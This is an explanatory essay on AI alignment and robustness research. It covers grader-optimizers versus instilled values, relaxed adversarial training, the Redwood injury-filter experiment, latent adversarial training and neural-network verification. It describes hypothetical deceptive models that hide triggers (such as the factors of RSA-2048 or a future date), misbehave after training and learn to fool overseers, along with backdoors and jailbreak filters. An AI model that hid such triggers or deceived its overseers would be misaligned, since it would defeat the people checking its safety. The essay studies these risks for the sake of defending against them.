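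Turner answered that Shah was treating two different designs as if they had the same flaw. He argued that an agent that cares about diamonds will produce them, while an actor that pursues high scores from a grader won't, even if the grader cares about diamonds, because the actor will fool the grader. He added that the values an agent holds directly can be imperfect. Shah thought that an AI with his present values would do about as well as one with the values he would hold after ideal reflection.

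Shah replied that he had never claimed values must be perfect, and that a grader needn't be perfect either, as long as the actor can't exploit its errors. He worried about values with the wrong target, which are more serious than a missing influence or two. For example, developers might reward an agent for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds. Or they might reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which led to diamonds in training, and later find that the agent is filling the universe with clear quartz.

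Another commenter defended Turner by arguing that developers who build a grader-optimizer must both instil the intended motivation and make the grader robust, whereas developers who instil direct values have only the first task. Shah thought that both tasks depend on judging a system's plans accurately. Developers who can't do that will sometimes reward the wrong thoughts and so instil the wrong values. If they can do it, they already have a robust grader. He conceded that judging plans 80% as well as one would like might be enough to instil good values, while a grader under attack from its actor might need more than 99%.

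Turner's case depends on that gap. In his view, developers who instil values must reward the agent correctly in the situations that arise in training, until it is capable enough to guide its own learning, whereas developers who rely on a grader must be right about every plan the actor might think of. In the earlier calculation, that could be the difference between 10 plans and 10 million. Turner rated instilling direct values as moderate to hard, and building a grader that leads to good results as extremely hard. He guessed that Shah would call the first hard and the second very hard, which would make much of their dispute one of degree.

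Shah and the commenter eventually agreed that it isn't obvious which design is more promising, although the commenter still preferred direct values. Shah leaned towards a grader for tasks where people don't yet know what they want, because the evaluation can change as they find out.

### Imperfect values under strong optimization

A related objection is that small differences between values might grow once a powerful agent acts on them. Shah imagines an AI that values diamonds and runs fleets of factories. The AI thinks of an energy-saving method that introduces some impurities. At that scale, an improvement of even 0.001% is worth a great deal, so the AI has to work out whether the impure stones still count as diamonds. By looking for more efficient methods, it is in effect also looking for weak points in its concept of a diamond.

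Turner answered that such an agent might stumble on errors of this kind but would want to avoid them, whereas a grader-optimizer seeks them out. He also compared two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. Their values differ, but he expected both to make diamonds even if they became superintelligent.

The example of pink and white diamonds and the example of quartz both involve a difference in values, but only the quartz example leads to disaster. Someone who prefers pink diamonds will still make diamonds under their best plan, while someone who values transparent rocks may do best by making quartz, because it is cheaper. An agent's values can be wrong about any number of inferior plans without doing harm, as long as the plans it likes best are also good by the intended standard. This condition is much weaker than agreement on every input. But a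 more capable agent can carry out plans that training never tested, and Turner's argument gives no general reason to expect the condition to hold for them.

### Systems trained against another system's judgements

Turner has no objection to using a grader in training, as long as the finished agent doesn't care about the grader's scores. But *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research nonprofit FAR AI, argues that a grader can also cause trouble during training. FAR AI notes that most alignment schemes use helper systems to train or check a main system, and it gives subjective ratings of how likely the main system is to exploit its helpers.

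| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model consults copies of itself and a new model learns to imitate the result | High | Low | Medium |
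| Tools for auditing a system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is greatest when the helper's judgements supply the reward. Training then strengthens whatever the helper overrates, even if the main system doesn't plan an attack. Reward models for language models give high scores to some gibberish, so developers usually penalise the trained model for straying too far from the original. Researchers have also measured how results suffer when optimisation goes too far. People can correct the helper during training, but new errors may appear faster than they can fix them, or they may be fooled themselves, as when a system learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

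A system that imitates demonstrations gains nothing by fooling a helper, but it can't do much better than the people it imitates. A model that consults copies of itself has an incentive to avoid questions that would make them fail, although one bad answer could spread to the answers that depend on it. Auditing tools supply no reward, but a laboratory is unlikely to discard an expensive system after one failed audit and will probably adjust the training and try again. If each new version has a 1% chance of fooling the audit and none of the adjustments fixes the underlying problem, there is a 63% chance that a bad system will pass within 100 attempts.

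These risks make Turner's requirement for training more demanding than it sounds. Developers need to judge correctly only the situations that occur in training, but training makes the misjudged ones more common. Suppose one behaviour in a million earns a high reward that it doesn't deserve. In 10 million random attempts, a system is almost certain to try at least one such behaviour. A planner that always takes the top score would adopt it, but the system won't necessarily do so, because a single reward changes its parameters only slightly. The reward still makes the behaviour somewhat more likely, so the next undeserved reward tends to come sooner.

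Turner and FAR AI agree on much. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR AI accepts that a main system with good aims might be exploitable without being dangerous, but is more worried about vulnerable helpers, because they can give the main system bad aims. It recommends keeping the main system and its helpers apart where possible, and using several independent kinds of check. It also suggests returning the main system to an earlier state from time to time and retraining it with the latest version of the helper. The helper then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick, which is easier than never being fooled.

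In March 2023, FAR AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if the system still failed on some inputs. For example, a self-driving car's reward model might give 1 for reaching the destination, −10 for a crash, and 3 for repeatedly circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. A prankster could use the stickers to keep the car circling, but its passengers would lose only time.

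## Requiring only acceptable behaviour, and searching over descriptions of inputs

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a standard that requires a system only to avoid catastrophe, but to do so on every input. A self-driving car that circles the block and one that speeds into a crowd both fail their training objective, but only the second violates this standard.

Developers can usually recover from ordinary mistakes. If a system does badly on unfamiliar inputs, they can label those inputs and retrain the system. But a powerful system might do irreversible damage the first time it fails, even if its average score is good.

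### What counts as acceptable

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, adopts two conditions from Christiano that any definition of "acceptable" has to meet:

- If a system always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, people can be happy with it.
- Requiring a system to behave acceptably at all times doesn't make training much harder.

Making the standard stricter helps to meet the first condition but makes the second harder to meet. "Never make a mistake" would satisfy the first but not the second. "Never launch a missile" is easy to obey but would not prevent most catastrophes. Christiano's standard allows honest mistakes and doing nothing, so a confused system usually has an acceptable option. The agent that walks up to a painted wall has behaved acceptably. Turner's man who is abusive only in one vacation home would still fail, because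 the standard applies to his behaviour there whether or not he ever goes back.

One reader pointed out that if we judge only by outcomes, there may be no behaviour that is acceptable on every input. An earthquake, for instance, can destroy a city whatever an AI system does. Under Christiano's definition, a failure therefore counts only if the system made a catastrophically bad choice in response to observations we have a right to expect it to handle.

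In practice, developers might require a more specific property that rules out catastrophe and is easier to check. Hubinger suggests corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown), non-deception, or myopia, which roughly means caring only about the immediate step. If a system is corrigible, people don't have to settle every value judgement before they release it, because they can keep correcting it.

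A second paper by Nayebi (2025) formalizes corrigibility in the off-switch game, a simple model of whether an agent will let a person switch it off. The agent has five separate objectives, covering deference, keeping the switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Their weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower-ranked objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that the probability of violating a safety property stays bounded even if the agent learns each objective with some error and plans imperfectly. His earlier lower bounds showed that aligning an agent with "all human values" is infeasible, but five objectives are far fewer. However, the theorem measures the learning error as a mean square, which can be small even when a learned objective is badly wrong on rare inputs.

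### Malign and benign failures

Christiano divides failures into benign ones, in which a system is merely incompetent, and malign ones, in which it uses its intelligence to pursue an unintended goal. A household robot fails benignly if it falls over on a strange kind of staircase, and malignly if it locks its owner in the cellar so that she can't switch it off. He mainly wants to rule out malign failures, and says that this narrower aim is important to his optimism.

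The division isn't always clear. For example, when a planner exploits a slightly inaccurate grader, a small error of competence becomes something like a malign failure. Christiano hopes that aiming for corrigible rather than optimal behaviour will make the division clearer, but calls that hope highly speculative.

He thinks malign failures are easier to rule out because of how networks acquire abilities. Training improves a part of a network only if that part affects what the network does on the training data, so a part that never does anything there can't have become intelligent. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it must use machinery that was already running during training, under conditions that happened to lead to good behaviour.

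He illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. After generations of selection, every human solves whatever problem the aliens set, and the humans appear completely loyal in behavioural tests. But if the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape. The aliens could learn this by looking inside the heads of ordinary humans working on ordinary problems, without staging a chance to escape.

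If Christiano is right, developers who understand a network's internal processing can look for malign failures in how it handles the training data, which is a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. Shah at first thought the argument assumed that a system can't behave intelligently on unfamiliar inputs. He was sympathetic to that assumption but not confident in it. Christiano replied that he meant only that the intelligent parts must do *something* on the training data.

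Even in this narrower form, we can learn more from the argument about the machinery than about what might redirect it. A network may regularly use its planning ability and also contain a test that has always come out negative. The test needs no intelligence, only a comparison and a connection to the planner. But the test also runs on ordinary inputs, so someone who could read the network well enough might notice it.

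### Failing inputs that nobody can produce

Adversarial training is the obvious way to enforce acceptable behaviour, but it can fail even when the adversary, the process that searches for failing inputs, understands the system perfectly. In an example devised by Christiano, a system behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, in which case it behaves catastrophically. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published for a factoring contest, and nobody has published its factors. The system can check whether two numbers in the input are the right ones by multiplying them, but the adversary would have to find the factors to produce the failing input. Similarly, it takes a while to discover by hand that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but only seconds to confirm it.

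Adversarial training would never find an input that makes this system fail. The system might then work for years until someone factors the number and the factors appear in a news story.

The same thing can happen with any condition that is easier to recognise than to bring about. Hubinger's example is a system that misbehaves when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The adversary can't show that such an input exists. The date is a more ordinary trigger. Much training data comes from the web, so a system could use the year to work out whether it is still in training, and wait until 2030 to misbehave.

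These examples involve deceptive systems, which behave well in training because they are waiting for something else. The same difficulty can arise without deception. Some future situations are too complicated for anyone to write out in full beforehand, and a system might fail in one of them for ordinary reasons.

### Penalising a description

Christiano's answer is to relax the adversary's task by letting it describe a failing input instead of producing one. For example, the adversary could describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. It is a predicate, a condition that each possible input either meets or doesn't.

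An overseer then judges the system on the description. In the simplest version, the overseer answers yes or no to whether the system would behave unacceptably on such inputs, and a "yes" costs the system a penalty of 1. Hubinger replaces this with a penalty that depends on probabilities:

1. The adversary examines the system M and proposes a pseudo-input α.
2. The overseer estimates how likely an input in actual use is to fit α.
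3. The overseer estimates how likely M is to behave unacceptably on an input that does fit α.
4. Training penalises M by the product of the two estimates.

In symbols, with x standing for an input in use and C(M, x) for "M behaves unacceptably on x", the penalty is

P(α(x)) × P(C(M, x) | α(x)).

This product is the probability that an input both fits the description and makes the system fail. It can't exceed the total probability of failure, so if the estimates are accurate, every pseudo-input gives a lower bound on that total. The adversary looks for the α that maximizes this bound. One reader noted that the bound equals the total whenever the description covers all the failing inputs, even if it also covers harmless ones.

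Suppose a system nearly always fails when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, and occasionally fails when a message claims to come from its developers. It never fails otherwise, and no input has both features.

| Pseudo-input | Probability in use | Probability of failure if it holds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.9 in a million |
| Claims to come from the developers | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 in a million |
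| Has either feature | 0.001001 | about 0.0029 | 2.9 in a million |
| Any input at all | 1 | 0.0000029 | 2.9 in a million |

An adversary that could name only one fault would choose the second, because it causes failures more often. The first fault would still cause about 900 failures in a billion uses.

The overseer can't estimate 0.9 by testing the system on the factors, since nobody has them. It has to read the network, find the comparison and work out what the network would do if it found a match. Hubinger thinks this may be manageable because the overseer can ignore many descriptions. If the system doesn't know about a property and can't test for it, the property shouldn't affect how likely the system is to fail.

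The second column is less stable than the table suggests. If an attacker learned what triggers the failure, inputs that fit "contains the factors" might go from one in a million to the most common inputs the attacker sends. An overseer that estimates what will happen in use therefore also has to predict what attackers will learn.

### How general a description may be

At one extreme, if each pseudo-input fits exactly one input, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. At the other extreme are descriptions such as "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone", which Christiano wanted to exclude. By definition, any system would behave unacceptably on such inputs, so a yes-or-no penalty would punish every system equally. He therefore asked that it be fairly easy for a system to behave acceptably on every permitted pseudo-input and that, if a system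 does fail on one, the adversary be able to find it easily.

Hubinger's penalty removes the need for a rule about which descriptions to permit. If a system is sound, inputs that would make it want to kill everyone are extremely improbable, so the product is tiny. But this moves the difficulty to the overseer. In the last row of the table, "any input at all" gives exactly the right penalty, but the adversary has contributed nothing, so the overseer has to work out the figure of 2.9 in a million unaided. A good description helps the overseer know which inputs to examine.

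One reader doubted that relaxation makes the adversary's task easy enough, because the adversary must think of the trigger while the system only has to recognise it. This is less of a concern if the trigger is already written into the network, where an adversary with good tools can read it. But some systems may behave well only because they haven't yet thought of an alternative. Such a system might become deceptive after thinking for longer or learning more about its situation, and the network would contain no trigger for the adversary to find.

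### An experiment with injuries in fiction

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, tested the simpler method, in which adversaries have to produce actual inputs. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. As an artificial example of a catastrophe, the researchers chose a fourth sentence that introduced or worsened a physical injury.

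They trained a second network, a classifier, to estimate the probability that a sentence was injurious, and did not change the model that wrote the sentences. The combined system drew sentences from that model until the classifier accepted one. If the classifier rejected 100 in a row, the system wrote nothing, which is acceptable under Christiano's standard.

The first version of the classifier learned from 166,210 examples labelled by people. Contractors then attacked it in three stages:

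- They wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss.
- GPT-3, an earlier language model, paraphrased those examples to make 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote injurious passages with a tool that marked the most influential words and suggested replacements, which gave another 4,904.

In an informal trial, one contractor found a successful attack every 20 minutes with the tool, but only one in three and a half hours without it.

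For the final comparison, Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers on equal amounts of data, with adversarial examples replacing some of the ordinary ones. They tested the classifiers on about 100,000 ordinary passages, 2,447 of which were injurious.

| Training data | Injuries missed | Estimated failure rate of the whole system | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 2 | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% |
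| Plus handwritten attacks | 3 | 0.0049% | 0 to 0.0100% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 0.0034% | 0 to 0.0080% |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% |

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the sentences were injurious, so the first classifier had already cut the rate by a factor of about 800. This reduction came mainly from a strict threshold. The classifiers rejected any sentence they rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious, which was more than half of the sentences proposed. Readers preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Avoiding the "catastrophe" therefore barely reduced quality, which supports Christiano's second condition, at least for this task.

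The adversarial examples themselves made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. The classifier missed two injuries both before and after training on them, which is too few to show much. The examples did help against attackers, as contractors took about twice as long to find each successful attack on the last classifier as on the first. But contractors still found attacks, and those that beat the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining faults seem to be mostly old ones that training had not removed.

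The training result is harder to interpret because the attacks and the final system used different thresholds. During the attacks, contractors only had to bring the classifier's score below 5%, because a stricter limit would have produced far fewer examples. The final system's threshold was about 25 times lower, so the classifier may have trained on failures unlike the ones that would get through in use.

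In an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for many more nines of reliability. He thought there were probably other kinds of attack they had made little progress against. He also said that the two tests roughly match two things a deceptive system might do. It could wait for clear evidence that training is over before misbehaving, which is a failure on unusual inputs, or it could misbehave at random so rarely that nobody sees it in training.

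The team's approach was hard to scale because human adversaries are slow and expensive. It also required every attack to be an actual passage that a contractor could think of and write down, which is the problem relaxation is meant to solve.

### Changing the network's internal state

Latent adversarial training is a practical way to relax the search. A network processes an input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The adversary takes an ordinary input and changes the activations partway through the network, instead of looking for an input that causes a failure. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the adversary searches for a change d, no larger than a set limit, that makes the rest of the network behave badly when it receives h + d. Developers then train the network to behave well despite the change.

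Suppose the system with the RSA trigger stores the result of its check in a single activation, which is 1 if the factors are present and 0 otherwise, and behaves catastrophically whenever that activation is above 0.5. The activation is 0 on every input the adversary can write, but an adversary who can add 0.6 to it directly can make the system fail without factoring anything. Further training can then cut the connection between that activation and the bad behaviour.

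A changed activation works much like a pseudo-input, because it picks out all the inputs that would have produced the same internal state. But an adversary can push a network into a state that no input could cause, and developers then spend effort on a failure that can't occur. Unlike Hubinger's formula, the method doesn't estimate how likely the state is to occur in use.

Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on networks that classify images, classify text and write text. Their adversary searched for any changes that made the network do its task badly, without targeting a particular failure. In most cases, the resulting networks were more robust to new kinds of attack than networks trained against altered inputs, and did better on ordinary data.

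Later that year, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a target, such as getting a chat model to comply with a harmful request. In one test, which closely resembles the factoring example, they used language models with backdoors, bad behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Targeted latent training helped remove the backdoors even when its users didn't know the trigger. This is good evidence that an adversary can elicit a behaviour without finding the input that triggers it. But other people had inserted these backdoors through a short period of extra training, and a backdoor that developed over a model's whole training might be more deeply embedded.

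In 2025, Alexandra Abbas and colleagues found that the method had concentrated a chat model's refusal of harmful requests in fewer internal directions. Compared with models trained in other ways, the model resisted attacks better when attackers used a different model to work out which direction to suppress, but was more vulnerable when they used the model itself. Training against one set of internal changes had apparently made another set more damaging.

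Readers who discussed the factoring example had foreseen other limits. A good system might need a harmless component that resembles a harmful one, such as a circuit that predicts what a hostile opponent will do. An adversary could activate that component and make the system look dangerous. A system could also scramble its check so well that no small change to its activations would trigger the failure. In the earlier illustration, an adversary limited to changes of 0.4 would not have found the failure.

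### Whether anyone can know that the search is complete

Shah doubted that any of these methods could give a guarantee, because adversarial training has to find every way in which a system could fail catastrophically, and missing even one could allow a catastrophe. He thought that an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but that it would be very hard to know that it had.

Christiano had raised much the same problem himself. If the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, a year of searching finds 24 failures, and a million years' worth finds 44. The world is far more complicated than any training procedure, so the 45th will still occur there. He considered three ways to address this. Developers can make the adversary's job easier, try formal verification, which replaces the search with a proof, or learn to read the network's internal processing. He expected to need a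 combination.

Hubinger's version also shifts the burden of proof. An overseer that can't understand a system should be uncertain about it and report that uncertainty. Suppose developers require a probability of failure below one in a million, and the overseer's estimate for a system it can't understand is 1%. The system fails the test even though nobody has found an input on which it misbehaves. The adversary therefore doesn't need to find every failure, provided that the overseer doesn't conclude a system is safe just because the adversary found nothing.

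This makes it easy to reject bad systems and hard to approve good ones. There must be a capable system that behaves acceptably and is transparent enough for an overseer to be almost certain that it does, and training must be able to find that system without many extra resources. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. If no method can make networks transparent enough, he thinks the proposal is unlikely to work, at least in this form.

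### An overseer built from the system it checks

To judge a powerful system, the overseer needs to understand it better than the system understands itself. Hubinger proposes creating such an overseer by amplification, for example by letting a person consult many copies of the system. The adversary and the overseer would both be amplified versions of the system. But if the system is deceptive, the copies reporting on it may be deceptive too.

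Hubinger replies that the overseer only has to handle the systems that training passes through, not every possible system. Developers can build the overseer from an earlier version that they trust. Suppose it takes at least 1,000 training steps before a new version could deceive an overseer built from the old one. The developers run 999 steps and then check for faults. If they find one, they test the version halfway through, then the middle of whichever half contains the step where the fault appeared, and so on. About ten tests locate that step, as long as the fault persisted once it appeared. The developers then return to the version just before it and train differently from there.

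With people closely involved at the start, each trusted version can check the next. But the scheme depends on the figure of 1,000, which nobody knows how to measure. If a system could become able to deceive its overseer within 200 steps, a check after 999 steps would come too late.

### Training a system to look acceptable

Training lowers the penalty, which depends on what the overseer believes. One reader objected that a system could therefore satisfy the overseer either by becoming acceptable or by becoming better at seeming acceptable. In the second case, the procedure would have made the problem harder to detect.

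Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He answered that the overseer's judgement has to be reliable only until a system becomes deceptive, which the method is meant to prevent. Until then, nothing in the system is trying to fool anyone. Training might still exploit accidental errors in the overseer's judgement, but he regarded this as ordinary overfitting, which he thought developers could solve.

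He later worked out that this answer requires the overseer to check for a property stricter than non-deception, such as myopia, that no deceptive system has. Systems that lack the property but aren't yet deceptive form a margin. If a system drifts into the margin during training, it gets a bad mark while it is still honest, and training pushes it back. A wider margin gives more warning but also rules out more systems that would have been safe and useful.

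The margin might also disappear as systems become more capable. Early in training, a system that begins to deceive will probably do it clumsily enough for the overseer to notice, and developers could come to rely on this. Later, a more capable system might deceive well from its first attempt, with no clumsy stage for the overseer to notice.

Clumsy deception is also dangerous because once a system is actively deceiving its overseer, the easiest way to lower the penalty may be to deceive more skilfully. From outside, this looks the same as success, because in both cases the overseer raises an alarm, training continues, and the alarm stops. Christiano similarly advises developers who find a potential catastrophe by reading a network to treat it as a near miss. Unless they have great confidence in their methods, they should seriously rework the project rather than train the failure away and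 carry on.

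## Guarantees over a bounded set of inputs, and the option to abstain

Formal verification aims to produce a certificate, a proof that a stated set of inputs contains no failing ones. The certificate covers every input in the set, including those no adversary could produce. To get one, developers have to choose the set and define failure mathematically. For an image classifier, the set is usually all images close to one photograph, and a failure is any wrong label.

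### Following intervals through a network

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit of a network could take. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The output is y = h₁ + h₂ − 1, and a value above 0 means "yes". For the input (1, 0), both hidden units are 1, so y is 1 and the answer is "yes". Suppose an attacker can change each of the two input values by up to 0.2.

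1. x₁ is then between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. x₁ + x₂ is lowest when both inputs are lowest, which gives 0.6. Its highest value is 1.4.
3. x₁ − x₂ is lowest when x₁ is lowest and x₂ is highest, which also gives 0.6. Its highest value is again 1.4.
4. y is therefore between 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and 1.4 + 1.4 − 1 = 1.8.

The lower bound is above 0, so the network answers "yes" on every input in the set, even though the set is infinite.

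If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.3, the hidden units range from 0.4 to 1.6 and the lower bound on y falls to −0.2. The proof fails, even though the network still outputs "yes" throughout the set. The bound is too loose because the method treats the two hidden units as independent. The unit h₁ reaches 0.4 only when x₂ is −0.3, and h₂ only when x₂ is 0.3, so no point in the set makes both units that low. Throughout the set, y equals 2x₁ − 1, which never falls below 0.4.

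*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses the same weights to illustrate this looseness. A tighter method, CROWN, expresses each bound as a linear function of the original inputs, and in the example it would find the exact formula, 2x₁ − 1. The looseness of interval bounds gets worse with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin substituted interval bounds for some of CROWN's intermediate steps, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer digit classifier and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

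### Exact solvers and aircraft collision avoidance

When a proof fails, either the property is false or the bounds are too loose. Splitting the set can show which. With changes of up to 0.3, h₁ is at least 0.7 and h₂ is at least 0.4 in the half of the set where x₂ is between 0 and 0.3, so y is at least 0.1 there. By symmetry, the same bound holds in the other half, which proves the property for the whole set. With changes of up to 0.6, the property is false, and a solver would eventually find a counterexample such as (0.4, 0), where y is −0.2.

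Solvers can also split on whether each hidden unit is on (above zero) or off. Once we fix the state of every unit, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can check it. But a network with 300 hidden units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, temporarily allows some hidden units to have the wrong value, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only when the repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so some checks are likely to stay slow.

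Reluplex was tested on a version of ACAS Xu, a system that issues turning instructions to aircraft to prevent collisions. This version consists of 45 networks with 300 hidden units each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the relative position, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a strong left turn. One property to verify is that if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that the way is clear. This property covers every encounter within a range of distances, angles and speeds, which is a much larger set of inputs than the neighbourhood of one recorded flight.

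The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

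### Voting over noisy copies

Exact solvers need every weight in the network, and they slow down as networks grow. Randomized smoothing works on a classifier of any size and doesn't need its weights. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee for it in 2019. The method makes many copies of the input, adds random normal noise with standard deviation s to every value in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. A small change to the input barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change the share of copies that get each label.

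With two classes, no change shorter than

R = s × z(p)

can alter the answer. Here p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

In the proof, the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary with the attacker moving straight towards it, as in the theorem about smooth image generators. If a share p of the copies falls on the winning side, the boundary is s × z(p) away from the input. If the attacker moves the input a distance r, the winning share becomes the probability that a standard normal variable is below z(p) − r/s. This share stays above one half as long as r is less than s × z(p).

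With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, z(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. In the worst case, a change of length 0.5 cuts the winning share from 99% to 91%, a change of length 1 cuts it to 63%, and a change of length 1.16 leaves a tie.

This is a small distance for an image. A standard image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over them alters each by 1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.003, or about three quarters of one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A change of the same length made to a single value could take it from 0 to 1.

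More noise increases s but makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers p. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test images against changes of length 0.5.

Taking more samples helps only a little. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 for s = 0.5. A million unanimous copies would raise the radius to only about 2.2. There is still a 0.1% chance that the estimate of p is too high and the certificate is wrong.

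### What verification tools could prove in 2026

In the annual verification competition, each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 tasks, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them.

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner proved all 18 properties set for this network, some of which allowed changes to all 150,528 of the network's inputs. The Llama 2 model on which Wolf and colleagues tested their theory of prompts has nearly a hundred times as many parameters as VGG-16. The 18 proofs also cover only small sets of images, so they are far from proving that VGG-16 is robust in general.

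Transformers are harder to verify than their size suggests. The competition included two that classify small photographs, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and limited pixel changes to 1/255. The winning tool proved 123 of the 200 properties set for these two networks, and another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. No tool produced a counterexample, but the designers of these tasks had removed most of the images for which they could find one, and they warn that the tasks may not expose a faulty verifier.

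Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer connecting 4,096 inputs to 262,144 hidden units take up about 4 gigabytes, and the bounds need more space on top of that. Dividing the work between two processors halved the peak memory on each.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. The table gives results for some recent networks trained this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a tool proved that the network gives the right label for every input in the neighbourhood.

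| Images | Permitted change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Larger photographs, 200 classes | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

At 8/255, the corresponding figures for the standard classifier that Salvatore and colleagues examined were about 95% and 0%. Raising the guaranteed share to about a third therefore reduced ordinary accuracy by more than a third. The certified figures are lower bounds, because a tool may run out of time on a neighbourhood where the network is always right. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left about 5% of 60,000 such tasks unsettled.

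Verifiers can be wrong. In the main part of the competition, the tool that came fourth gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network might behave differently from what was proved very close to a boundary. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that another program can check.

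When the input is only a few numbers, a certificate can cover nearly every input a system might receive. One group of tasks concerned small networks for keeping controlled systems safe, where two to six numbers describe the system's state. A given property had to hold at every state within fixed limits. Three tools settled all 12 tasks, proving the property in six and refuting it in six.

### Certificates for text

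The neighbourhood of a sentence is harder to define. Replacing every word can preserve the meaning, while adding "not" can reverse it. One set of competition tasks handles this by using a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Its designers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted them all to such lists, and drew the smallest box that contained them. The property to check is that a small classifier gives the same correct label everywhere in the box. For example, the classifier might have to recognise every version of the question "Are you a robot?".

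The best tools settled all 1,080 of these tasks, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any real sentence. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proofs do not cover the language model that produces its inputs.

A simpler certificate protects a filter against added text. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 in which the filter checks the prompt as received, then without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the filter would catch a harmful prompt on its own, an attacker can't get it through by adding up to 20 tokens to the end, because one of the versions checked is the original. The method gives no protection against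 an attacker who rewrites the prompt, and each extra check adds a chance of rejecting something harmless.

SmoothLLM applies voting to prompts by randomly changing characters in several copies. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack then succeeds with at most a small probability. Even the weaker assumption is false if a prompt that works through its meaning still works after a few misspellings, as it may. The certificate for images assumes only a limit on the attack's size and nothing about how the attack works.

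*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which studies attackers who tamper with training data, explains why guarantees for classifiers don't carry over to a language model's replies. A guarantee for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same, but an attack that changes the third token affects everything after it. These guarantees also count any change as a failure, although a reply that begins with "To" instead of "You" may be no more harmful.

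### Learning when to abstain

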